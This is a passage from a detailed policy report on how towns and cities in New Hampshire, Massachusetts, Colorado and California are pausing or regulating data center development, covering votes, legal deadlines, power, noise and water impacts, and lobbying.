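A town that can halt pending projects may still want to let some continue. During its six-month pause, Aurora, Illinois, allowed developers partway through the process to file a conditional application or a hardship appeal. They could then proceed under the new rules, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings. This is a fair compromise because the developer avoids much of the delay, the neighbors get the newer standards, and the city has a stronger defense if someone sues.

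Tara Miller, another member of Join Unite, wants Colorado to regulate data centers because she thinks a "city by city" approach isn't working. She has a good point, particularly about pending applications. Aurora can write better rules for future data centers, but only the legislature can change the date that exempts Microsoft from them.

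## Bow and Massachusetts: pauses that voters or town boards must adopt

Voters make the zoning rules in Bow, New Hampshire, which has no city council that could adopt a moratorium in one evening. They will probably not vote on a data center pause before March 2027, about six months after residents began protesting. Most of the Massachusetts communities that have acted on data centers are cities, whose councils can move faster. Northampton took two months from its first draft to its final vote.

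### How a New Hampshire town adopts a pause

Nottingham, a town of about 5,200 people, went through the whole process in 2026, so it is a good guide to what Bow still has to do. Tom Moulton, a local businessman, had proposed a data center in a business park he owns. In late May he withdrew the application because of the public reaction, hours before the planning board was due to review it. Residents packed a school gym that night anyway to oppose any future data center, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham residents say they don’t want a data center in town* (2026). The town then took these steps:

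1. On June 3 the planning board's chair, Drew Stevens, announced a draft 12-month moratorium, and the town's lawyer reviewed it.
2. On July 1 the planning board voted unanimously to send it to the voters. About 30 residents attended, according to NHPR's *Nottingham’s 12-month moratorium on data center construction heads to a town vote* (2026).
3. The select board, the elected board that runs a New England town between town meetings, set the date for a special town meeting.
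4. On September 8 residents voted at the polls and adopted the moratorium by 1,335 to 143, according to WSHU's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026).

New Hampshire normally requires only a simple majority for a zoning change, and Nottingham's moratorium got 90 percent of the vote. One couple told a reporter they vote for opposite parties but agree on data centers.

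The vote came 97 days after the announcement, about as long as Aurora's council took between its first failed vote and its successful one. Delay does less harm in New Hampshire than in Colorado if the town gives early legal notice of the new rule, because the rule then covers applications filed after the notice. This mattered to Nottingham because Moulton was reportedly considering bringing his plan back by the end of June.

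Nottingham is using the pause to write permanent rules, which could include a ban. A subcommittee is due to recommend them in time for the annual town meeting in spring 2027. The moratorium expires about six months after that meeting, so if voters reject the rules, the town could try again at another special meeting.

New Hampshire law also lets 25 voters petition to put a zoning change on the ballot, and it goes to voters as the petitioners wrote it. A planning board can revise its own proposal after a hearing, which is safer if the wording is challenged in court.

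In New Hampshire's cities, the council decides. Rochester's council has considered prohibiting data centers in every zoning district except the Recycling Industrial District, where a developer would need a conditional use permit. The planning board supported the proposed text, but suggestions at the council's hearing required more discussion, according to the City of Rochester's *City Council holds public hearing to discuss data centers in Rochester*.

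### What is known about the project in Bow

On August 31, 2026, Donald Kreis, the state official who represents residential customers in utility matters, posted online that a developer was considering a data center of "up to 200 MW" in Bow. *Possible hyperscale data center eyed for Bow* (Rains, 2026) reports that an executive of the utility Eversource had mentioned the project at a meeting with state energy staff. A town official then confirmed that a company had held high-level talks about it. Residents therefore learned of the project by accident, before anyone had filed an application with the town.

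An earlier clue appeared in federal records in April, when Granite Shore Power, which owns the closed Merrimack Station coal plant in Bow, filed an agreement for Eversource to study a 350 MW connection to the grid. The filing gives no exact location and does not describe the project as a data center. The request was the largest of several such requests Eversource has received in New Hampshire, according to NHPR's *Bow in talks to become site of new data center* (2026).

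Nobody has publicly explained the gap between 200 and 350 MW. The larger figure could include room for expansion, or the two could describe different plans. At 85 percent of maximum load, the 150 MW difference would equal the electricity use of about 100,000 average American homes. Bow should ask about this first, because the larger version might need grid upgrades that the smaller one doesn't.

Merrimack Station, the last coal plant to operate in New England, is the most likely site for a data center. It has a grid connection, access to the Merrimack River for cooling and 343 acres of company land. When the plant closed in September 2025, Granite Shore Power said it would use the property for solar power and batteries.

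The public does not know who would operate the data center, how it would be cooled or where its power would come from. The power source matters most for the neighbors' health, because gas turbines without emissions controls pollute the air. An opinion column in News From The States suggests that New Hampshire's limited gas infrastructure would make it hard to convert the plant to gas. That makes large turbines less likely in Bow, but a developer could still propose smaller ones.

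Eversource's study is also weak evidence of whether the project will go ahead. The utility has to answer every developer that asks about a connection, and a spokesman said it was "concerned" about the effects of very large users on the grid. A study costs little compared with a data center, so many developers probably request one for sites where they never build.

### Who would gain and who would live beside it

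Kip McDaniel, who chairs Bow's select board and sits on its planning board, would not confirm the talks but argued for considering a project. He said Bow has spent 15 years trying to attract business and that its real estate is worth about $2.5 billion. If a data center added $300 million of land and buildings, the town could raise the same revenue with a tax rate about 11 percent lower. The $300 million excludes the servers, which would probably be untaxed.

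This is a serious argument in a state that relies on property taxes, but only Bow would get the benefit. Beth Hamilton-Karas lives in Pembroke, just over a mile from the plant and closer to it than most Bow residents (Gopalakrishnan, 2026, *‘Please, do not allow this to happen’*). Jane Frink of Hooksett, another neighboring town, worried about water from the site flowing downriver. Both went to Bow for a rally before the select board's September 22 meeting.

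Their concern about distance is reasonable. A hundred cooling units that each measure 70 dB at 50 feet would together produce about 50 dB a mile away if distance alone reduced the sound. Air, ground and trees would reduce the level further, and the company could choose quieter equipment. But people in Pembroke could hear the site without having a vote on it or a share of its tax revenue.

A weakness of deciding by town vote is that Bow's voters may reject a project that would have helped the region, or accept one whose noise mostly reaches people outside the town. Bow could reduce the second risk by measuring background noise on the Pembroke side of the river and setting a noise limit there as a permit condition.

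### The petition and the December hearing

More than 800 residents signed a petition for a one-year pause, according to WZID's *Bow Planning Board to hold public hearing on moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). That is roughly one in ten of Bow's about 8,200 residents. Supporters raised the usual concerns about electricity costs, water, noise and the environment. Granite Shore Power replied that a moratorium could deprive the town of tax revenue, jobs and the chance to redevelop the plant.

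The planning board held its hearing on December 3 in the high school auditorium. Outside, Heather Johnston held a sign asking what had happened to the renewable energy park, and about a dozen other people carried signs, according to Wisniewski (2026), in *NH residents voice mixed feelings on one-year data center moratorium in Bow*. Granite Shore Power had itself announced the solar and battery plan for the park.

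Most people at the hearing opposed a data center. About half a dozen Bow residents said the town should consider one for the jobs and tax relief, according to WZID's *Public hearing on Data Centers draws supporters from both sides* (2026). A hearing is a poor measure of what a town thinks because people who feel strongly are more likely to come, and some attendees in Bow came from elsewhere. Nottingham's vote is better evidence that a pause could pass, though Nottingham had no closed power plant to replace on its tax rolls.

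The ordinance would pause all "Large, Resource Consuming" developments for 12 months. Town officials plan to refine it and hold another hearing on January 7, then decide whether to put it before voters in March.

### What the revised text has to get right

The phrase "Large, Resource Consuming" could help Bow in court. The state's test is about strain on local services, so a rule based on demand for water, power or fire protection fits it better than one based on what the building does. Such a rule also makes it harder for Granite Shore Power to argue that the town singled it out.

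But the phrase needs numerical thresholds. Without them, the pause could cover a food processor or a hospital expansion, and a developer could argue that it didn't cover its own project. A water threshold alone would miss dry-cooled data centers, which an electricity threshold would include. Bow would do best to set both and cover any project that exceeds either one. An electricity threshold of 20 MW, close to Seattle's limit, would exempt most ordinary businesses.

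The planning board also has to write findings about Bow's own services. It could start by asking the fire chief what a large data center would require. When voters in Templeton, Massachusetts, debated a similar pause, their fire chief, David Dickey, warned that his department lacked the staff and equipment to fight a large battery or industrial fire, according to Citizen Portal. A similar statement from Bow's chief would be more useful to a judge than testimony about electricity bills.

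New Hampshire towns usually vote on the second Tuesday in March, which is March 9 in 2027 and March 14 in 2028. The state limits moratoriums to one year, so one that voters adopt in March 2027 would expire about five days before they could vote on permanent rules at the next annual election. Bow can avoid this gap by giving legal notice of those rules during the winter of 2027–28, since the notice would cover new applications until the vote. It could also call a special meeting, as Nottingham did.

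The same notice rule probably protects Bow now. If Granite Shore Power or a partner files an application in January, the town can argue that it gave notice of the moratorium before the December hearing. Completely rewriting the moratorium would weaken that argument, because a developer could say that the December notice described a different rule. The town therefore has good reason to refine the text but keep its basic purpose.

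### Governor Ayotte's statewide moratorium

Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican then running for re-election, said on September 2 that she opposed "putting any data center in the state of New Hampshire". Dario (2026) reports in *Ayotte opposes potential Bow data center, plans to propose statewide moratorium* that she planned to include a moratorium in her next state budget and thought it should last "a period of years". The state would use the time to study electricity costs, water and noise.

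Ayotte's main reason was the price of electricity. She said the head of ISO New England, which runs the regional grid, had confirmed that a large data center would raise prices in New Hampshire and across New England. Wholesale prices could plausibly rise if new supply doesn't keep up. But this is a weak argument for a moratorium in one state, because a data center in Massachusetts or Connecticut would draw on the same grid and affect the same prices.

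The proposal could not take effect before July 2027 unless the governor issued an executive order. If Bow's voters adopt their own pause in March, it would cover the four months before July and continue into 2028. If they don't, a developer could try to file an application before the state acts.

Bow also can't count on the legislature to agree. Earlier in 2026, Democrats introduced Senate Bill 439 to regulate data centers statewide. Republicans amended it to allow data centers by right on any land zoned for commercial or industrial use, and to stop towns from regulating them more strictly than other development. The Senate tabled the bill in May. A similar law could undo Nottingham's moratorium and the ban that voters in nearby Canterbury adopted in March.

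The talks in Bow became public less than six months after Canterbury debated that ban. During the debate, one resident called the ban frivolous and doubted that any data center would come, according to NHPR (2026). That was a reasonable view in a state with only ten small data centers.

### Two-thirds votes and the attorney general in Massachusetts

Zoning changes are harder to pass in Massachusetts than in New Hampshire. They generally need a planning board hearing and then a two-thirds vote, although the state has lowered the vote requirement for some housing measures. The council votes in cities, and town meeting usually votes in towns. Any voter can attend town meeting in towns of fewer than 6,000 people. Larger towns can elect representatives to it instead, according to GBH's *Can the New England town meeting fix American democracy* (2023).

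The two-thirds rule can decide the outcome. Templeton's town meeting adopted the data center pause, which a resident, Rachel Herman, had proposed by petition, but a separate pause on battery storage failed because it did not reach two-thirds. In Holyoke, the city council banned new data centers by nine votes to four in June 2026, according to NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* (2026). A 13-member council needs nine votes to reach two-thirds, so one changed vote would have defeated the ban.

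The state attorney general then reviews every bylaw that a town meeting adopts and can reject any that conflict with state law. The review can take 90 days, but an approved zoning bylaw applies from the day of the vote, so a developer gains little by applying during the wait. City ordinances don't need this approval, so Northampton's pause could take effect immediately.

Cities still pay attention to the attorney general's decisions. Before Holyoke's vote, the city's law department pointed out that the attorney general's office had already approved a temporary data center measure. Council president Tessa Murphy-Romboletti, who voted against the ban, suggested that a moratorium would be legally safer, according to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026). She is probably right, because the state's courts have accepted temporary limits tied to planning, and a city that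 permanently excludes a lawful business has more to justify. Even so, a zoning ban on one industrial use is far from certain to fail.

### Northampton's pause

Northampton, in western Massachusetts, acted without any known proposal for a data center. A Coca-Cola plant on Industrial Drive was about to close, and residents feared that a data center might replace it, according to *As Coca-Cola plant closes, Northampton weighs rules for AI data centers* (Cammalleri, 2026). In August, Councilor Laurie Loisel suggested that the city form a committee to study data centers.

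The draft that councilors presented on September 3 would pause data centers for 365 days and let the council add 180 more. Loisel hoped a moratorium would "take the heat off" and let the city consider the question calmly. Two other councilors worried that the draft was too broad. Chris Stratton wanted to allow for businesses that run their own servers. Meg Robbins proposed exempting computer rooms and telecommunications equipment that support another lawful use, and mentioned the $5 million that nearby Holyoke had received for quantum computing.

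The planning board and a council committee both unanimously recommended the pause. The full council unanimously adopted it on November 5, after debating whether to add limits on electricity use (Cammalleri, 2026, *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers*). It is unclear whether the final version kept the 180-day extension. If it did, the pause could last until early May 2028.

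The study committee is the best part of Northampton's plan. The September proposal called for ten members, including five residents with relevant expertise, and a report by April 1, 2027. That would leave seven months to write rules, hold a hearing and vote before the first year ends. The council did not vote to form the committee until October, so the report may come later. Even a summer deadline would leave the city better placed than Morris, Connecticut, whose draft set no deadline for the work.

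### Why Amherst rejected a moratorium

Amherst, a college town near Northampton, was the main community in western Massachusetts still deciding in December. Its 13-member town council rejected a two-year moratorium by 12 votes to 1 on November 16. The council was already considering a permanent ban, and the vote had little to do with support for data centers. Three of the ban's nine sponsors had suggested the moratorium to give the town time to decide which facilities the ban should cover, according to *Town Council Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Ban Still Under Consideration* (Keene, 2026).

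The three withdrew the proposal after one of them, Andy Churchill, realized that the town could not grant permits for data centers while the hearing on the ban was open. This is consistent with Massachusetts law, which protects a permit from a new rule only if it is issued before the first notice of the hearing on that rule. The open hearing therefore already had most of the effect of a moratorium. Council president Mandi Jo Hanneke took over the proposal so that members could discuss it, and cast the only vote in favor.

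Hanneke reasonably thought it was better practice to write a bylaw outside a hearing. The protection lasts only while the town keeps moving toward a decision, so an open hearing is poorly suited to two years of study. Churchill expected to finish the ban in a few months, which would avoid the problem. The joint hearing of the planning board and a council committee resumes on January 6.

Councilors still have to agree on a definition. Churchill wanted to exempt small data centers at colleges, universities and health care facilities, while Sam MacLeod wanted no loophole for "some behemoth" that might buy a property. A size limit like Groton's would probably satisfy both. Jennifer Taub said members were already discussing what level they would accept, so the result may be more a limit than a ban.

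Jill Brevik reminded the council that residents had asked it not to spend much time on something the town clearly didn't want. This is the best practical argument for skipping the moratorium. A town with few staff and no applicant can reasonably settle the question in one vote, as long as it writes the definition carefully.

### Projects behind the other Massachusetts measures

Lowell, a city north of Boston, already has a data center. Markley Group, which rents space to other companies, arrived in 2015 with overwhelming support and then expanded rapidly in a residential neighborhood, according to *Lowell Politics* (2026). On March 10, 2026, the city council voted 10 to 0, with one abstention, to ban new or expanded data centers for a year. Lambert (2026), in *Is Your Community Ready for a Data Center?*, gives the ban's length as 360 days and reports that the council had approved an ordinance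 in January, probably as an earlier step.

Lowell's case should interest towns that welcome a first data center building, because by the time neighbors objected, the company already had a site, customers and equipment there, and the city could only restrict its growth. Lowell's pause ends in early March 2027, well before Northampton's, so it will be an early test of whether a Massachusetts city finishes its rules on time.

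After Holyoke passed its ban, the backers of one data center project told NEPM that they had not had enough chance to explain how it differed from others, including its use of hydropower. A two-year moratorium would have given the council time to examine the hydropower claim, but supporters of the ban thought the city could "make history" and didn't want to settle for a moratorium, according to Athol Daily News' *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (2026).

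Westfield's council had to approve its 12-month pause twice. The first vote, on June 18, was unanimous, with about a hundred residents present (The Reminder, *Westfield council supports moratorium to halt new data centers*, 2026). The second was due on July 6, and The Reminder later reported that the council had approved the pause (*Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium*). Greenfield's council unanimously adopted a one-year pause in September (Schofield, *Greenfield City Council adopts one-year moratorium on data centers*, 2026). By August, Athol's planning board had only sent a draft to the town's lawyer (Athol Daily News, *Athol Planning Board advances data center moratorium*, 2026).

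| Community | Measure | Stage reached | Known project | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northampton | One-year pause | Adopted November 5, 2026 | None; fear about a closing factory | Cammalleri |
| Amherst | Two-year pause | Rejected November 16, 2026 | None named | Keene |
| Amherst | Ban | Proposed; hearing resumes January 6, 2027 | None named | Keene |
| Lowell | One-year ban on new or expanded sites | Adopted March 10, 2026 | Markley Group's expansion | *Lowell Politics* |
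| Westfield | 12-month pause | Adopted, summer 2026 | Unclear | The Reminder |
| Greenfield | One-year pause | Adopted September 2026 | Unclear | Schofield |
| Easthampton | Pause | Adopted by early November 2026 | Unclear | Cammalleri |
| Agawam | 270-day pause | Adopted by early September 2026 | Unclear | Feyre |
| Holyoke | Ban | Adopted June 2026 | A project that would use hydropower | NEPM |
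| Shutesbury | Ban | Adopted by early November 2026 | Unclear | Cammalleri |
| Templeton | Pause | Adopted by town meeting | Unclear | Citizen Portal |
| Athol | Pause | Draft under legal review in August 2026 | Unclear | Athol Daily News |

Most of these places may never see a hyperscale proposal. Commercial electricity in Massachusetts costs 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a national average of 15, and land is also expensive, according to *Bracing for the data center boom* (Klein, 2026). A 20 MW data center running at 85 percent of capacity would pay about $13 million more a year than at the national average. Large users often get better prices, and a city with its own hydropower, such as Holyoke, may offer them, so the high state average is less of a deterrent there.

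In September, Governor Maura Healey signed an executive order requiring a data center to get local approval before state agencies can advance its permits, Feyre reported. A refusal in Northampton or Westfield would therefore also hold up the state permits. A proposed state Senate amendment, *Data Center Moratorium and Coordination Council*, would go further and bar both municipalities and state agencies from approving any data center of 20 MW or more until November 2027. It is unclear whether the Senate adopted it.

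## San José: from a pause to permanent standards

San José's leaders want more data centers, which sets the city's pause apart from those in Bow and Northampton. On November 17 the council paused approvals for about three weeks so that new projects would have to meet a common set of standards. Residents kept demanding a moratorium because they wanted the city to study the projects' combined effects before it set the rules.

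### What developers plan to build

San José had about 20 data centers operating and six more under construction in August 2026, according to a city official quoted by the local news site San José Spotlight. Another five were seeking approval. By early December, ten were under review, according to *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters* (2026), a report in Santa Clara University's student newspaper, The Santa Clara.

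Many more projects are at an earlier stage. The Sierra Club counts 34 in the city's pipeline and complains that the public has no details about most of them (*San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments*, 2026). GovTech reported that PG&E has received applications for 7.2 gigawatts of new data center demand, most of it in the San José area. The area's share is therefore at least 3.6 gigawatts, roughly what 34 projects of 100 MW each would need. Developers probably won't build everything they have applied for.

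The table shows the projects on the city's public list in July, from City of San José's *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects*.

| Site | Floor area (square feet) | Maximum power | Filed | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks | 579,000 | 99 MW | July 2015 | Approved January 2017 |
| Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 397,205 | 99 MW | November 2019 | Approved April 2025 |
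| Fortune Drive | 522,194 | 91 MW | February 2022 | Approved May 2023 |
| Orchard Parkway | 630,000 | Not listed | November 2022 | Under review |
| South 1st Street | 238,000 | Not listed | October 2024 | Under review |
| Terraine Street | 240,000 | Not listed | April 2025 | Under review |
| West Trimble | 206,250 | Not listed | June 2025 | Under review |
| Park Avenue | 457,125 | Not listed | August 2025 | Under review |
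| Silver Creek Valley Road | 516,000 | 99 MW | July 2026 | Under review |
| Rue Ferrari (research) | 300,000 | 49 MW | September 2025 | Approved December 2025 |
| Disk Drive (research) | 482,790 | 250 MW | March 2026 | Under review |

The three approved data centers average about 190 watts per square foot, close to the density planned in Delaware City. At that density, the six under review would draw about 440 MW. Adding the Disk Drive project brings the total to about 690 MW. Running at 85 percent of that maximum, these projects would use as much electricity as about 480,000 average American homes, which is more homes than San José has.

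The city does not count the last two projects as data centers. It defines a data center as a business that rents server space to other companies, and calls a site that uses 20 MW or more for its owner's own work a "large energy-use project". The Disk Drive entry is almost certainly Google's 250 MW development in Alviso, at the city's northern edge. Masheika Allgood, a data center researcher, told San José Spotlight that the city could not be trusted on standards while it was processing this project, which Allgood considers the largest data center in the Bay Area (republished in Local News Matters, 2026). Google says the project is a research and development facility.

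The project's expected power use gives Allgood some support. At about 520 watts per square foot, it would be two to three times that of any of the approved data centers. That suggests rooms full of AI chips, though a laboratory that tests such chips would need them too. The city's definition also fits the industry poorly, because a technology company that fills a building with servers for its own AI models isn't renting them to anyone.

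### Why the city wants them

City officials estimate that each large data center will bring in $3 million to $7 million a year in utility and property taxes. For a city of about a million people, that is $3 to $7 per resident, so one project makes little difference. If all eleven projects that were under construction or seeking approval in August were large and went ahead, the city would collect $33 million to $77 million a year. That larger sum explains why officials think more about the projects as a group than about any one site.

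Mayor Matt Mahan also argues that refusing data centers would push "the jobs and industries of the future" to states with weaker environmental rules. This argument is stronger on carbon emissions than on jobs, since a finished data center employs few people. It doesn't address the objections of Alviso residents, because a data center in Nevada would not harm them.

In July 2025 the city announced a partnership with PG&E to make data centers and other large energy projects easier to develop. The agreement requires PG&E to provide the power and improve the grid, according to San José Spotlight. PG&E has a financial incentive to agree, since a regulated utility earns a return on what it builds. The partnership made some residents suspect that the city had already decided. Erica Garaffo, who works on large power users for the city manager, replied that data centers get no "pre-approval or a fast-track"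 and that each goes through public hearings.

The approval dates mostly support Garaffo. The quickest of the three data centers took about 15 months to approve, and the Alviso one took more than five years. Rue Ferrari took only three months, but its owner was amending an earlier approval for a warehouse.

### Who could approve a project

A data center in San José needs a special use permit, which the city considers at a Planning Director's hearing. The planning director is a city employee, so a project could win approval without a vote by elected officials. The council votes if the land has to be rezoned. According to the Sierra Club, it voted despite protests to move ahead with a rezoning that would allow data centers on a former IBM property.

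California law treats a large group of backup generators as a power plant. If a site's generators could produce more than 50 MW, the developer also needs a license or an exemption from the California Energy Commission. The commission can exempt only plants of up to 100 MW, and only if it finds that the project would not substantially harm the environment or energy resources. The 100 MW limit probably explains why three of the projects in the table are designed for exactly 99 MW.

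The California Energy Commission, for example, wrote the *San Jose Data Center EIR* because the project's gas-fired backup generators exceeded 50 MW. An environmental impact report (EIR) is the detailed study that California requires before agencies approve a project with significant effects. The commission's *San José Data Center 04 Notice of Preparation of an EIR* started the same process for another site.

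An exemption removes the need for a state license, but the city still makes the land-use decision. For the 99 MW site in Alviso, which has 224 backup generators, the city relied on the state's review and made its own decision on the permit. According to city documents, this project was due before the planning commission in March 2025, so appointed commissioners had a role in at least one recent case.

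Whether the project crosses the 50 MW threshold depends on its generators, whatever the city calls the building. If Google installed enough of them to run a 250 MW site through a power cut, the project would be far over the limit for an exemption and need a full license. A laboratory that could shut down for a few hours would need much less backup, so the number of generators would be good evidence of what the Alviso building is for. The city's description mentions a substation and a switching station but no generators.

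### From the first letter to the November halt

In April, seven months before the council acted, five local groups asked the city to stop processing data center proposals. In their letter, Sierra Club's *Pause All Data Center Proposals to Allow for Community Outreach* (2026), they asked for the pause to last until the city had consulted residents properly. On June 10 a council committee instead told the city manager to write uniform standards. Councilmember David Cohen, whose district includes Alviso, opposed pausing development in the meantime, San José Spotlight reported.

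Residents opposed new AI data centers at the city's first listening session on August 19, according to *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers* (Sos, 2026). Alice Kaufman of Green Foothills, an environmental group, warned that the city was giving developers a "perverse incentive" to apply before the standards took effect. Officials replied that approvals take so long that anyone applying in August was unlikely to get one before then.

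Both sides had a point. Filing early gains a developer much less in San José than in Aurora or Seattle, because California doesn't protect projects from new rules until late in their development. But the officials' answer covered only new applications. The Orchard Parkway project had been under review since 2022 and could have won approval at any time. Kaufman also pointed out that if a pause would affect no projects, as the city implied, the city would lose nothing by adopting one.

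Cohen thought a moratorium could cause major economic disruption. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said moratoriums signal to companies that a community is "closed for business" and that cities should work out reasonable rules with the industry. A long moratorium might well have that effect, but a short one while the city finished rules it had already promised would be unlikely to drive away companies that wait a year or more for permits anyway.

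Gaines (2026) reported in *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns* that hundreds of residents, faith leaders and young activists came to a meeting at City Hall on October 15, where many called for a moratorium and Mahan defended the city's plans. Four weeks later, Mahan and four councilmembers, including Cohen, proposed to stop approvals until the standards were ready. Mahan told KQED that the city would not let anyone rush a project through under the old rules, the risk Kaufman had described in August. The council agreed to the proposal on November 17, and Menconi attributed the decision to growing public pressure.

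### Why residents still wanted a moratorium

The council's halt was due to last three weeks, until its vote on the standards. The city had already drafted them, so the halt was meant only to keep projects from winning approval before the standards took effect, not to give the city time for more study.

Residents wanted a moratorium long enough for the city to study health and environmental effects and strengthen the draft. Linda Hutchins-Knowles, who founded the Silicon Valley chapter of the climate group Mothers Out Front, said of city leaders, "They're just making it look like they're listening." Approvals could resume once the council adopted any standards, even weak ones.

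They mainly wanted to study the combined effect of several projects in one place. Deborah York, who lives in Alviso, asked for a single study before the city added 1.2 gigawatts of demand there, which would equal the demand of the whole campus proposed in Delaware City. The two entries on the city's July list that are clearly in Alviso add up to only 349 megawatts, so York's figure may include projects that the city hasn't published. This discrepancy is a reason for the city to disclose more.

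The total matters for generator exhaust because a regulator could reasonably accept the emissions from one site after another without ever considering their sum. Under the Texas estimate for diesel engines that run 100 hours a year, the generators at a 99 MW site would emit about 48 metric tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx). At 1.2 gigawatts, they would emit about 580 tons. Actual emissions should be lower, since most operators probably test for fewer hours and some use gas engines.

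California already requires each environmental report to discuss other nearby projects. But separate reports, written years apart and sometimes by different agencies, can cover only the projects known at the time. A single study for Alviso would be much more useful, and York's request seems reasonable.

Instead of imposing a citywide moratorium, the council may do better to adopt the standards and delay approvals only in Alviso until the study that residents want is done. California's emergency procedure would require the council to describe an immediate threat, and much of the evidence for one would have to come from that study. The ten pending applications would help show that the threat was immediate, but a limited delay would be easier to justify.

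It is also unclear whether the November halt covered Google's project, because the council stopped approvals of data centers and the city doesn't call Google's site a data center. The standards will probably be broader than the halt, since KQED reported that they would also apply to other large energy-use projects.

### What the draft standards would require

KQED reported that the rules would set minimum standards for new projects, and that Mayor Mahan called them "some of the highest, strictest" anywhere. By December, he was calling them the strongest in the nation. It is unclear what numerical limits the draft sets for noise and exhaust, and those limits will largely determine whether he is right.

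**Energy.** Data centers would have to use renewable power. KQED had earlier described the requirement as carbon-neutral electricity, a looser standard that can include nuclear power and, under some definitions, purchased offsets. Either version would cut the emissions linked to a data center's electricity if it led to new clean power plants, but neither would reduce the load on PG&E's local lines or the exhaust from on-site generators. Operators would also have to report their electricity and water use regularly, so residents could compare it with what developers had promised.

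**Water.** Developers could choose between recycled water and a cooling system that uses little water. All three approved data centers in the table would probably have met this rule, since two use air cooling and the one in Alviso uses recycled water. Cohen has said the city already asks developers to do what the standards will require, which seems to be true for water. The rule would matter more for the other large energy projects. Rue Ferrari will use about 26,000 gallons of drinking water a day, roughly a fifth of what the median data center studied by Cooley and Shimabuku withdraws.

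**Wastewater.** When cooling water evaporates, it leaves behind metals, salts and treatment chemicals, and operators flush the concentrated remainder into the sewer. The draft would require monitoring of that discharge. Hutchins-Knowles worries about drinking water, but most of San José's treated wastewater flows to San Francisco Bay, so the Bay is probably at greater risk. Allgood wants a study of which chemicals data centers discharge and whether the city's treatment plant can remove them. The city would need that study, in addition to monitoring, to decide how to respond. Air-cooled sites largely avoid the problem.

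The draft would require data centers to install sound dampeners. Critics say it does too little about constant low-frequency sound, which dampeners may not reduce much. Limits for each frequency band would be stronger, since the city could measure whether they worked. Some residents also cite infrasound, but the evidence that it causes harm is much weaker.

In its June order, the committee asked for standards on backup generators, and critics say the resulting draft doesn't do enough about exhaust from diesel and gas engines. The Bay Area Air District provides another safeguard by issuing its own permits. But requiring Tier 4 engines and staggered tests would add little to the cost of a data center and would address the most specific part of the critics' complaint.

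**Distance from homes.** It is unclear whether the draft sets a minimum distance. A rule like Aurora's proposed 750 feet would conflict with San José's own plans, because three pending projects would put a data center on the same site as apartment towers. The one on South 1st Street would have 1,164 homes next to a seven-story data center. The city lists two of the three as options that the owner may not choose. If the council wants to allow such buildings, it will have to rely on its indoor noise limits to protect residents, instead of the distance rules used elsewhere.

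**Labor and payments.** Mahan said the rules would require union labor and rule out subsidies, according to Focal News. Companies would also pay toward affordable housing, public spaces and a fund to lower residents' electricity bills, but it is unclear how much. The fund will need large contributions to lower bills noticeably. San José has roughly 330,000 households, so taking one dollar a month off every bill would cost about $4 million a year, as much as the city expects to collect in taxes from a typical large data center.

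Mahan has proposed separate legislation to ban PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that researchers have linked to health problems. Some refrigerants and cooling liquids contain them, so a ban could change how companies cool their chips. The standards would not apply to data centers already operating, according to Focal News' *San Jose Residents March for Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Angelina Cayabyab, a resident who used to work for the air district, wants developers to disclose whether a data center is for AI. Disclosure would be useful, but an owner can replace ordinary servers with AI chips later. A permit limit on power and water would be easier to enforce.

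### The planning commission, the march and the vote

The planning commission voted unanimously on November 18, the day after the halt began, to recommend the standards. It asked for one significant change, which would give commissioners the authority to approve new projects (Chu, 2026, *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards*). A decision by a public board is harder to miss than one at a staff hearing, and several people have to defend it, though residents still couldn't vote out the commissioners, who are appointed. The council should accept this change even if it rejects everything else the critics want.

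The recommendation did little to satisfy residents, who had already argued in October that the draft fell short on health and the environment (Chu, 2026, *San Jose's draft data center development standards fall short*). Marcos Espinoza, co-founder of Alviso in Action, thought the city was writing the standards to make approvals easier for companies, and said his group's feedback had not changed the draft. Cohen's office replied that it had held a listening session in Alviso and met with many groups. At a meeting in another district, Councilmember Michael Mulcahy acknowledged that many people wanted a moratorium and asked them to hold the council to the process it had chosen. The Santa Clara reported that Mulcahy left before residents spoke.

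Dozens of residents marched against the planned expansion on Saturday, December 5 (KTVU, *South Bay residents call for moratorium on data center expansions*, 2026). An organizer from Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action said the city should not approve any data centers until it had much stronger standards. Mahan answered that city staff had spent more than six months on the rules and held over 50 community meetings. That is a lot of consultation, but the number of meetings gives little indication of whether they led to changes in the draft.

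Companies and unions held their own meetings with officials. KQED reviewed the city's lobbying records and found that data centers and large energy projects were the most-discussed subject in the second half of 2026. *San José Council to Decide Data Center Rules After Record Lobbying Surge* (Focal News, 2026), which appears to describe the same review, reports that lobbyists had 264 contacts with officials on the subject between June 28 and November 28, about 12 a week, compared with 193 on housing developments. The 264 contacts made up nearly 38 percent of all lobbying contacts.

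Manuel Pineda, the deputy city manager in charge of the city's data center programs, had the most contacts, with 32. More than a dozen of his meetings and calls were with Prologis, a real estate company pursuing sites in the north and south of the city. Google met several times with Mahan and councilmembers about its Alviso project. Jean Cohen, who leads the South Bay Labor Council, a federation of local unions, met with Mahan and nine councilmembers, who together hold ten of the council's eleven votes.

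A rule that requires union labor makes each approved data center more valuable to union members, while a long moratorium would delay their work. This gives Mahan organized support for the standards, but the labor rule doesn't address residents' complaints about noise and exhaust.

Mahan defended the meetings. He said officials should record them publicly, and that environmental and labor groups also need to bring lawyers and technical experts to argue over a code's details. His defense is fair, since people who build data centers know things that the city's planners don't. Davina Hurt, who directs government ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, said residents should be able to see "who was in the room and why". Residents can't tell from the number of contacts whether lobbying weakened the rules. The city could help by publishing each version of the draft with the changes marked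 and explained.

KQED expected the council to approve the standards on December 8. Approval would end the halt and allow the ten projects under review to move toward a decision by the planning director, or by the planning commission if the council accepts the commission's request.

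## Contra Costa County: organizing that grew out of refinery disputes

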